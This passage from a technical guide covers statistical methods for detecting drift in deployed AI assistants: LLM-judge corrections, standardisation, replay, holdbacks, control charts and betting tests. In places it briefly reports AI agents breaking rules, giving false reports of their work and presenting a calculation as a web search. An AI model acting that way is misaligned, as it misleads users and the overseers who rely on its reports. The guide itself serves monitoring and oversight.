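If the operator knows the judge's sensitivity $a$ and its false-flag rate $b$ (one minus the specificity), the earlier formula for the measured rate, $m = ap + b(1-p)$, can be solved for the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

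$$\hat p = \frac{m - b}{a - b}$$

In the baseline case this gives the correct rate, $(0.0278 - 0.02)/(0.80 - 0.02) = 1\%$. But if the specificity has fallen to 0.97 and the operator still uses 0.98, the corrected rate is 2.3%, so the contradiction rate appears to have more than doubled because of the judge's error. If $m$ falls below $b$, the estimate is negative.

The operator has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from sessions that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

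$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{(a-b)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{k_0} + \hat p^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{k_1}\right]$$

where $k_0$ is the number of labelled sessions without a contradiction and $k_1$ the number with one. Take 20,000 sessions scored by the judge, with $k_0 = 500$ and $k_1 = 100$. The standard error is 0.8 percentage points on an estimate of 1%, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Almost all of the error comes from the middle term, because 500 ordinary sessions are too few to tell a false-flag rate of 2% from one of 1.5%. Getting the standard error down to 0.25 points would take about 8,400 labelled ordinary sessions.

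For a rare event, checking only the flagged sessions takes much less work. The judge flags about 556 of the 20,000 sessions, and a person who read a random 200 of those would find that about 29% are real. The rate of confirmed contradictions would then be 0.8%, with a standard error of about 0.1 points. This is lower than the true 1% because the judge misses a fifth of the cases, but it no longer depends on the false-flag rate. The second pass in Tang and colleagues' pipeline served a similar purpose. The confirmed rate can still move if the judge starts to miss more real cases, so unflagged sessions still need auditing.

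### Can one calibration serve both versions?

Estimates of $a$ and $b$ from one labeled sample may not hold for later versions of the system. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of real contradictions changes, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether a session contains a contradiction. A new version can break that condition. For example, if it states its claims less directly, the judge may miss more of the conflicts between them.

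*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one model's calibration for another can reverse a comparison between them. The denominator of the correction, $a - b$, is Youden's $J$, a standard measure of a test's quality. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and any mismatch in the calibration produces an error proportional to $1/J$. When Fiedler compared two small models on biology exam questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing a calibration between models with different $J$ produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In simulations with a weak judge and a large enough gap in $J$ between the models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

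Those judges were much worse than the one in the example above, whose $J$ is 0.78. The amplification is mild at that level, but a one-point error in $b$ still becomes a 1.3-point error in the estimate, which is larger than the rate itself. The operator should therefore label fresh samples from both before and after a change. Fiedler also found that the PPI++ method held up better in the simulations. It takes the rate in a human-labelled sample of the version under study and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all the data and the judge's rate on that sample.

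### One judge or several

Two recent papers seem to give conflicting estimates of how much noise judges add. When Kaplan had a judge score the same 600 replies twice, 98.5% of the labels matched, and the judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in comparisons between models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 answers to safety prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

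The two results are compatible because Kaplan repeated one judge and Messing switched between judges. A judge can give consistent ratings and still be stricter than another judge. Ordinary standard errors leave out this difference between judges, and in Messing's safety and ideology examples they were 53 to 70% too small. (These figures are from the current version of Messing's paper; Kaplan cites 40 to 60%.) The true standard errors were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large, which would raise the 0.95 points in the earlier example to between 2.0 and 3.2.

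More data does not fix this. Messing drew samples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and had one judge with one set of instructions score them. The target was the average over all the judges and instructions in the study. The usual 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and set of instructions.

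How much this matters to an operator depends on whether the claim is about a level or a change. If an operator reports that its assistant contradicts itself in 2% of sessions, another judge might well give 4%. But a frozen judge's strictness mostly cancels out when the claim is that the rate rose by half a point in June. Messing's multipliers are therefore too pessimistic for drift, provided that the judge handles the old and new answers equally well.

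### Weekdays, holidays and other cycles

All three rates probably vary with the day of the week, since many systems have different users and tasks at weekends. In an invented example, an assistant handles 2,000 user turns each weekday, with a correction rate of 9%, and 1,000 turns on each weekend day, with a rate of 12%. The rate rises by three percentage points every Saturday and falls back every Monday. Over any seven consecutive days it is 9.5%, so operators should compare whole weeks.

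Holidays distort even that comparison. If traffic on a public holiday is like a Saturday's, a week with one holiday has a rate of 9.8%, and a week with three has a rate of 10.7%. Comparing Christmas week with the previous Christmas removes the holiday effect, but the model, the users and the product may all have changed during the year. It is usually simpler to mark holiday weeks in advance and leave them out.

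Other causes, such as a marketing campaign or a school term, will go unidentified. The operator can estimate their combined effect from weeks when the system didn't change. Suppose each week's correction rate has a standard error of 0.36 points, calculated from the sample size and clustering, but the rates over eight such weeks have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Variances add, so the unexplained variation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6^2 - 0.36^2} = 0.48$ points.

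The 0.48-point part of the spread doesn't shrink as traffic grows, so even with unlimited sessions, the minimum detectable change between two single weeks would be $2.8 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.48 \approx 1.9$ points. Averaging four weeks on each side would halve that if the weeks are independent, but would mean waiting a month. Eight weeks also give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2.

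### Levels and volumes for the three rates

The table gives the volume needed in each period to detect a rise of one fifth, for example from 10% to 12%, with 80% power. The starting rates are rough guides because they depend heavily on definitions. For reopened tasks, the nearest well-measured figures are the shares of code changes that developers revert, which Kraishan put at between 6% and 15%. The two correction rates correspond to the narrow and broad definitions used for coding agents. None of the rows adjusts for calendar effects. The rows for corrections include a design effect of 2.9, while the others assume independent events and so give minimum figures.

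| Rate | Typical level | Likely main source of noise | Volume per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen rate | 5 to 15% of finished tasks (10% used here) | Shared causes and the calendar | 3,800 tasks |
| Correction rate, narrow definition | About 5% of user turns | Clustering within sessions and users | 24,000 turns |
| Correction rate, broad definition | About 45% of user turns | Clustering, and users who change their minds | 1,400 turns |
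| Contradiction rate, perfect judge | 0.1 to 1% of sessions (0.5% used here) | Too few events | 86,000 sessions |
| Contradiction rate, judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity | The same | False flags | 610,000 sessions |

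## How can a changed system be told from changed users or tasks?

Statistical tests can show that a rate has changed by more than chance would explain, but not whether the cause is drift. The rate can also change because different people are using the system or because they are asking it to do different things.

The coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied supply realistic numbers for a mix shift. They found 0.132 misalignment episodes (faults that the developer objected to) per user turn in code editors and 0.051 on the command line. Suppose that both rates stay fixed while the command line's share of turns grows from 20% to 60%. The overall rate before and after is

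$$0.8 \times 0.132 + 0.2 \times 0.051 = 0.116 \qquad 0.4 \times 0.132 + 0.6 \times 0.051 = 0.083$$

The rate falls by 28% although no agent behaves differently. With 20,000 turns in each period, that fall is more than six standard errors, even with a design effect of 2.9.

### Holding the mix fixed

Standardisation removes this effect. The operator computes the rate separately for each group of tasks or users, then averages the groups with the same weights in every period:

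$$S_t = \sum_g w_g\, r_{g,t}$$

Here $r_{g,t}$ is the rate in group $g$ during period $t$, and $w_g$ is a fixed share, such as the group's share of turns in the first period. With weights of 80% and 20%, the standardised rate in the example is 0.116 in both periods.

Standardising can also expose drift that a shift in the mix hides. Suppose the agents get worse during the move to the command line, and both rates rise by a fifth, to 0.158 and 0.061. The overall rate still falls, from 0.116 to 0.100, while the standardised rate rises to 0.139.

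This weighting adds some noise. In the second period, code editors account for 40% of the turns but 80% of the weight, so the standard error is about 1.6 times that of the raw rate. Weighting by the average of the two periods' shares reduces this to about 1.2 times.

Tang and colleagues faced a shift of this kind, because the command line's share of their sessions grew over time. When they re-estimated their trends separately for editors and the command line, the share of broken rules still grew in both. The share of false reports also grew in both, but neither increase was statistically significant on its own. Their fitted trend for the overall rate is a fall of about 0.12 episodes per turn over fifteen months. At the average rates for the two settings, even a complete switch from editors to the command line would account for only 0.081 of that fall, so something else must have changed as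 well.

Standardisation can correct only for differences that the log records. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and an operator could standardise for that. But the estimated value of a typical fixing session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by about 32%. If more valuable repairs are also harder, the tasks labelled "fixing" became harder over the same period.

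Suppose users correct the system in 4% of turns on easy repairs and 12% on hard ones. If hard repairs grow from half of all repair turns to 70%, the correction rate for repairs rises from 8% to 9.6%. Standardising by kind of work doesn't remove any of this increase, because easy and hard repairs count as the same kind.

The groups should also depend only on facts settled before the system acted. Session length is risky because a system that makes more mistakes may cause longer sessions. The expertise ratings in Anthropic's study would cause a similar problem. A model assigned them based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. If Claude got worse and users corrected it more, some sessions would move into a higher expertise group, and a comparison within groups could miss part of the decline.

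### How users change

Users' reactions can change a great deal with experience, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found for Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

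Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The product's default settings also steer new users towards approving every action, and experienced users may bring harder tasks. Selection probably contributes too, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day.

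An operator whose interruption rate rose from 5% to 7% might therefore just have more experienced users. Rapid growth would lower the rate by bringing in beginners. Claude Code's user base, for example, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Many interruptions are also not complaints. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves.

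Experience also seems to make users better at getting good answers. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points for conversations about the same task, and 4 points after further adjustments for the model, type of use and country. Anthropic notes that the data leave out people who signed up a year ago and then quit. Those who stayed may be people whom Claude suited from the start.

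Users may also check a system's work less closely as they come to trust it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. A general rise in leniency doesn't explain the pattern, because approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period, from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

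Yu and colleagues take the drop in comments as evidence that reviewers got into the habit of approving agents' work, but better code would also attract fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Similarly, an operator who saw the correction rate halve could not tell from that alone whether the system had improved or users had become less careful about checking its work.

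Dissatisfied users may leave. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic counted a session as abandoned if it ran into trouble and failed without producing any code. Among sessions that ran into trouble, apparent novices abandoned 19%, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 users are struggling and correct the system in 30% of their turns, while the other 900 do so in 8%. If everyone is equally active, the overall correction rate is 10.2%. If 50 of the struggling users then quit, the rate falls to 9.2%, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the system has improved.

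Bad publicity has the opposite effect. If a system makes a mistake in 10% of turns and users object to half of the mistakes, the correction rate is 5%. After a news story about the system's errors, users might check more carefully and object to 70% of the same mistakes, which would raise the rate to 7%. A new "fix this" button could also raise the rate by making it easier to complain. The operator should log the dates of interface changes and press coverage as well as model releases.

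Users change their requests too. tianpan.co's *Your Users Drift While Your Model Stands Still* describes regular users who shorten a careful request for a family itinerary to "tokyo 5d kids redo march", and others who write long, defensive instructions after a bad answer. The post offers no data on how common this is. Its advice to track prompt length and split every quality metric by how long users have had the product is sensible. But the post goes too far in saying that a score that is flat for new users and falling for old ones is user drift "by definition". An update that damaged the system's memory feature could produce the same pattern, because only users with something stored in memory would notice.

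### Which comparisons can separate the causes?

The table lists the remedies roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Stratification: comparing within each kind of task or user | Within each group, nothing relevant has changed that the log doesn't record |
| Comparing the same users over time | Those users have kept the same habits, standards and tasks |
| Comparing before and after a dated release, with a group that didn't get it | Without the release, both groups' rates would have moved by the same amount |
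| Replaying logged requests through both versions | The replay reproduces the context and tools, and the logged requests resemble current ones |
| Keeping a random share of traffic on the old version | The old version really stays the same, and the two groups don't influence each other |

Comparing the same users over time removes the effect of people joining and leaving, but not the effect of experience, because every user has more experience in the second period. An operator can check for this by also comparing newcomers from different periods, for example the first ten sessions of people who joined in May with the first ten of people who joined in June. Those groups have equal experience but contain different people. If corrections rise in both comparisons, neither experience nor turnover alone is likely to explain the rise.

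Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the date by fitting a model for each reviewer that included both the number of past reviews and the date. Experience predicted approval, while the date hardly did. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the model can separate the two effects only if reviewers worked at an uneven pace.

A dated release provides a sharper comparison, especially if some users didn't get it. Suppose an operator updates the assistant on its website on 1 June but leaves the one in its mobile app alone. Corrections rise from 9% to 12% of turns on the website and from 8% to 10% in the app. The estimated effect of the release is the difference between the two changes:

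$$(12 - 9) - (10 - 8) = 1 \text{ percentage point}$$

The app's users provide an estimate of what would have happened on the website without the release. This assumes that the two rates would have moved together, which the operator can test by checking whether they did so in the weeks before the release. The method adds noise because the estimate combines four measured rates. If each has a standard error of 0.36 points, the estimate's standard error is 0.72 points, and the minimum detectable change is about 2 points. An estimated effect of 1 point would then be weak evidence that the release changed the rate.

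Without an unaffected group for comparison, the timing of a change can mislead about its cause. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT through several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a single model's use, and such updates would themselves count as drift.

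The absence of a jump is also hard to interpret. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no sudden increases when new models came out. Anthropic reasonably took this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, but a release could also have a gradual effect, because users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

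### Replaying logged requests

Replay directly compares two versions of a system on real conversations. Williams and colleagues used it to predict how a new model would behave. They picked user messages at random from recent conversations, deleted everything after each one, and had the new model write the next answer. A judge with fixed instructions then checked the answers for each kind of misbehaviour, and did the same with real traffic after the release.

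Replay predicted the right direction for 84% of the rates that later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was less useful for rates that changed little. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing would change. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

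Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own traffic. The model and requests were the same as in real use, so the rates should have matched, but for some categories they differed widely. The replay environment caused the mismatch, probably because it ran the model through different software. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. An operator should therefore run both versions through the same replay environment, because comparing the new version's replayed answers with the old version's logged ones could make a difference in software look like drift.

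Agents that use tools are harder to replay, since the files and websites they worked with may have changed, and running an untested agent on live systems is dangerous. For coding sessions inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

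Replay is well suited to contradictions within one answer. Contradictions across turns need more care, because the earlier turns in the log contain the old version's claims. If the old version said that delivery was free and the new one correctly says that it costs €5, the judge will record a self-contradiction, even though the new version didn't make the first claim. One solution is to replay only the opening requests of sessions. Another is to replay logs from both versions through both versions, so that each also continues the other's conversations.

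Corrections and reopened tasks still can't be measured this way, as was true for repeated runs. Suppose a user asked for a price in euros, the old version gave it in dollars, and the user wrote "I asked for euros". If the new version gives the price in euros, that complaint no longer makes sense, and the log doesn't show what the user would have written instead. A model could simulate the user, but it would have to reproduce how readily real users notice mistakes and complain about them, which the operator doesn't know.

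Users also adapt their requests to the system they have. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a target picture in ten or more attempts. They randomly assigned each person OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting. People with plain DALL-E 3 got 0.0164 closer to the target on a similarity scale than people with DALL-E 2, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

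Jahani and colleagues then replayed prompts from the DALL-E 2 group and the plain DALL-E 3 group through both models. They ran all the prompts at the same time, in case either model had changed since the experiment. Giving the DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3 improved the pictures by 0.0084, or 51% of the full difference. The rest came from people writing prompts that made use of the better model.

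The result of a replay therefore depends on whose requests the operator uses. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts did only 0.0020 better on DALL-E 2 than the DALL-E 2 users' prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. Replaying the DALL-E 3 users' prompts through both models would thus show an improvement of $0.0164 - 0.0020 = 0.0144$, far more than the 0.0084 from the DALL-E 2 users' prompts. An operator who replays only old requests could miss much of what a new version does once users adapt to it.

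### Keeping some users on the old version

In a randomised holdback, the operator keeps a randomly chosen share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. Both groups experience the same holidays, news stories and interface changes. Random assignment also gives them the same initial mix of requests and readiness to complain, apart from chance differences, so a later difference between the groups is an effect of the new version. The users' reactions are real, so the method works for all three rates.

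*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind in a design product, though it tested a new feature rather than a new model. A fixed calculation sorted users into 1,000 buckets by their pseudonymous identifiers. After a four-day trial with 1% of users in each group, 100 buckets kept the existing way of generating designs and 100 got a new one. Because the sorting was permanent, each user stayed in the same group from one visit to the next. This matters for reopened tasks, which an operator should attribute to the version that finished them. One outcome was a correction rate from an AI judge, which the researchers had not checked against human labels.

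The product also moved to a newer model during the study. If both groups get the new model, the two features can still be compared fairly, but the control group no longer runs the old system. To measure drift, an operator has to freeze everything for the control group, including the model, prompts, tools and settings.

Random assignment can still produce unequal groups by chance. In the customer support tests reported in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), the researchers checked for this before comparing results. They confirmed that the groups had similar traffic and similar rates of escalation to a person before the experiment began. The same staff handled escalations from both groups, so differences between support teams couldn't affect the outcome.

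A small holdback can be enough for a busy product. For example, a product might have 100,000 user turns a week, a correction rate of 10% and a design effect of 2.9. With 10% of turns in the holdback, the minimum detectable change after one week is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for an even split. In the earlier example, which compared two successive weeks, calendar effects kept the minimum detectable change above about 1.9 points. With a holdback, anything that moves both groups equally cancels out, so more traffic keeps improving the precision.

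Changing the harness alone can have a measurable effect. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gave two groups of users the same model but let only one group's agent search code by meaning as well as by exact text. Users whose agent had both kinds of search kept 0.3% more of its code, and 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files.

Most companies run such tests for each release and then move everyone to the winner. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests of GitHub's coding assistant that compared each candidate with the version in use at the time, but did not directly compare the final version with the original. Small losses can therefore add up unnoticed. If five releases in a row each raise the correction rate by half a point, and each test can reliably detect only increases of a full point or more, all five may pass even though the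 total increase is 2.5 points. Keeping one small group on the original version would reveal the total, but those users would go without improvements for longer, and the operator would still have to give them security fixes.

Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. If the new version drives unhappy users away, those who remain may correct it less often, and it will look better than it is. The operator should also compare how many users in each group are still active. Colleagues who share an account or a set of instructions can influence one another, so in business products it is safer to assign whole companies.

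Unlike replay, a holdback also captures people's adaptation to the new version, which made up about half of the gain in Jahani and colleagues' experiment. A holdback is therefore the better measure of how a release affects users. Replay is better for finding out whether the system itself now answers the same request differently. An operator who has the resources for both should use both.

The hardest case is a change the provider doesn't announce. The operator can't hold back an update it doesn't know about, but it can permanently send 10% of users to a dated model version and the rest to the provider's general alias. If the alias moves to a new model, the two groups will start to differ. This comparison won't catch a change in the serving software behind both versions, because that would affect both groups alike.

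### What an outsider can do

Customers and researchers often have no access to a provider's old versions or logs, but they can save the answers they get today. If they send the same requests every month, either real ones or a fixed panel of questions, they can compare the new answers with the old ones even after the provider has withdrawn the old model.

Public chat logs are a good source of realistic requests. Williams and colleagues tested this by having three GPT-5 models regenerate the last answer in 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used the resulting rates of misbehaviour to predict the rates in real use. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. This is only weak evidence about a single release.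 It also applies only to chat, since WildChat contains no agents working with tools.

An outsider who has usage logs but no access to the old version can look for a comparison group that a change in the system would not have affected. For example, a company whose staff use assistants from two providers can compare the correction rates for both. If both rates rise in the same week, the staff or their work probably changed. If only one rises, and the increase persists among the same people doing the same kinds of task, drift becomes more likely. The staff may still have started giving that assistant harder jobs.

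## How should alarms be set when the rates are checked every day?

The 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier calculations applies to a single comparison, but an operator who checks a dashboard every morning makes a new comparison each day. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30} = 79\%$. An operator who follows three rates in ten groups of users runs 900 tests in that time and should expect about 45 false alarms. After a month with that many false alarms, staff will probably ignore real ones too.

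Checking more often causes more false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined the common practice of repeating a 5% test on a rolling window each time a new observation arrives. The repeated test raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, where the aim is to notice a change quickly without too many false alarms beforehand. The average run length, the average number of days until an alarm, can describe both speed and false alarms. It should be long while nothing has changed and short once something has.

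### Control charts

Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. The operator plots each day's rate around its usual level $\bar p$ and investigates if it falls outside

$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is that day's denominator. For a correction rate of 10% and 2,000 user turns a day, the limits are 8.0% and 12.0%. Chance alone puts a normally distributed rate more than three standard errors from its mean on 0.27% of days, so the average run length with no change is about 370 days.

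That figure assumes independent turns. With the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier example, the true standard error is 1.7 times as large, so the limits are only 1.76 true standard errors from the centre. The rate then falls outside the limits by chance on 7.8% of days, or about once every 13 days.

The repair is to estimate the spread from a past period when the system was stable. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes a simple way to do this. The operator first expresses each day's rate as a number of ordinary standard errors from the mean, $z_i = (p_i - \bar p)/\sigma_i$, then averages the absolute differences between successive days and divides by 1.128:

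$$\sigma_z = \frac{\text{average of } |z_i - z_{i-1}|}{1.128}$$

The constant 1.128 is the average absolute difference between two independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The new limits are $\bar p \pm 3\sigma_i\sigma_z$. If turns are independent, $\sigma_z$ is close to 1 and the limits barely change. With a design effect of 2.9, $\sigma_z$ is about 1.7 and the limits widen to 6.6% and 13.4%.

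The correction can be very large when volumes are high. The textbook chapter *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives 20 weeks of data on the percentage of emergency patients the NHS saw within four hours. With about 280,000 patients a week, the ordinary limits are only 0.12 percentage points either side of the average of 95.3%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Laney's formula gives a $\sigma_z$ of about 11, and all 20 weeks fall inside the new limits. The ordinary limits could easily be too narrow for a busy AI product as well.

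Weekdays and weekends need separate centre lines. In the earlier example, the correction rate was 9% on weekdays and 12% at weekends, when there were half as many turns per day. On a single chart centred on 9.5%, each weekend day would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm, even with limits that allow for clustering.

Limits estimated from past data are also uncertain. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a standard baseline study of 25 small samples underestimates the spread half the time, and by more than 10% one time in ten. Underestimating it by 10% cuts the average time between false alarms from 370 days to 144. A month of daily rates contains less information than such a study, so larger errors are likely. The chapter recommends widening the limits to compensate, by about 15% in an example with 100 baseline values.

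The normal curve approximates counts of rare events poorly. If a system produces five contradictions a day on average, the upper limit is 11.7, but a day with 12 or more will occur by chance about once every six months, four times as often as the normal curve implies. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, which concerns adverse events in hospitals, sets its limits by simulating an unchanged process and choosing the limit that gives the desired false-alarm probability. An operator could do the same for contradictions.

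### Small changes that last

A control chart treats each day separately, so it is slow to detect a small lasting change. A cumulative sum chart, or cusum, adds up the small excesses instead. If $y_i$ is the day's distance above the usual level, in corrected standard errors, the sum is

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k)$$

starting from zero, with an alarm when $C_i$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. Subtracting it every day keeps pulling the sum back towards zero while nothing is wrong. (A second sum, with the sign of $y_i$ reversed, detects falls.)

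The chapter on time-weighted charts uses a simulated series with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, in which the mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher from the eighth value onwards. The values below are converted to a correction rate that is normally 10%, with a corrected standard error of 1.14 points. The sum was 0.14 after day 7.

| Day | Correction rate | $y_i$ | $C_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.2% | 1.95 | 1.59 |
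| 9 | 12.2% | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 12.1% | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 11.3% | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 11.6% | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

No single day was three standard errors above normal, so a control chart would have given no alarm. The chapter also compares average run lengths, in days if the operator adds one value a day:

| Lasting rise, in standard errors | Correction rate goes from 10% to | Control chart | Cusum |
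|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 12.3% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 13.4% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cusum detects the small shifts about four times as fast and the largest slightly more slowly. Many factories therefore run both charts. Doing so would cause a false alarm roughly every 200 days. After a release, the operator can start the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard error from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

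Dashboards often show a seven-day rolling average, but the operator shouldn't put that into a cusum. Successive values share six days of data, so one bad day would enter the sum seven times.

The closely related Page-Hinkley test adds up how far each value falls below the running mean of the series, less a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the total has moved far enough from its previous extreme. It needs no separate baseline, but a slow decline also lowers the running mean, which hides part of the change.

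*AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes how the public tracker AI Stupid Level applies this test to 25 commercial models. The tracker runs fixed tests of coding, reasoning and tool use, with a separate detector for each model's daily median score on each suite. The tolerance is 0.01, and the alarm threshold is 0.30 for coding and reasoning and 0.50 on three consecutive days for tool use. If these constants refer to scores between 0 and 1, a lasting fall of 5 points adds at most 0.04 a day and takes at least eight days to trigger an alarm on coding or reasoning. On 8 November 2026, none of the 75 detectors had fired. That makes a large, lasting fall unlikely, but a fall of a point or less would never have triggered an alarm.

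AI Stupid Level also runs a quick hourly test, which raises an alarm only when a score falls by at least 12 points and the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) is below 0.01. The 12-point minimum is essential because the 25 models get 18,000 hourly checks in 30 days, and the p-value rule alone could give up to 180 false alarms for each time window it covers. When the tracker's operators inserted 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50 into old data, the test caught all of them, with a median delay of four hours.

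### Tests that allow any number of looks

Control charts and cusums will give a false alarm if they run long enough. Some newer tests limit the probability of ever giving one, however often the operator checks the rates. These tests work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose the usual correction rate is 10% and the operator is worried about a rise to 12%. The operator starts with an imaginary €1, multiplies it by $0.12/0.10 = 1.2$ after each turn with a correction, and multiplies it by $0.88/0.90 \approx 0.978$ after each turn without one. If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

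$$0.1 \times \frac{0.12}{0.10} + 0.9 \times \frac{0.88}{0.90} = 1$$

so the bet has no expected profit. The running total is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that such a total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. An alarm at €20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole life of the system. The multipliers must average 1 given everything that came before, so many turns from the same user would spoil the guarantee. Taking one turn from each user avoids most of this problem.

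*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected delay as about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm probability and $\mu$ is how much the logarithm of the total grows per observation after the change. In its example, $\mu = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1\%$ give a delay of 92 observations. Changes in usage rates are usually harder to detect. For a rise from 10% to 12%, $\mu$ is only 0.0021, so reaching €20 takes about 1,400 turns, or two weeks at 100 turns a day, each from a different user.

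The 14-day delay applies if the change comes on the first day. The bet loses money while nothing is wrong. If the change comes after 30 days, the total has typically shrunk to about a quarter of a cent by then, and the alarm comes about 43 days after the change. With smaller bets, the total shrinks less before the change but also grows more slowly after it. The operator could start again at €1 after each release, but every restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm.

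Li used a betting test of this kind to check whether the judge had changed. The judge regularly rescored a fixed set of items that people had already labelled, so only a change in the judge could alter the gap between its scores and the human labels. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the betting test detected the change in all 60 runs. A Page-Hinkley test that Li had calibrated to limit false alarms detected it only 8% of the time. Whenever a judge-based rate triggers an alarm, an operator could run the same check before blaming the system.

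### Combining human labels with a judge's

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to an interval. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every look, so it has to be wider.

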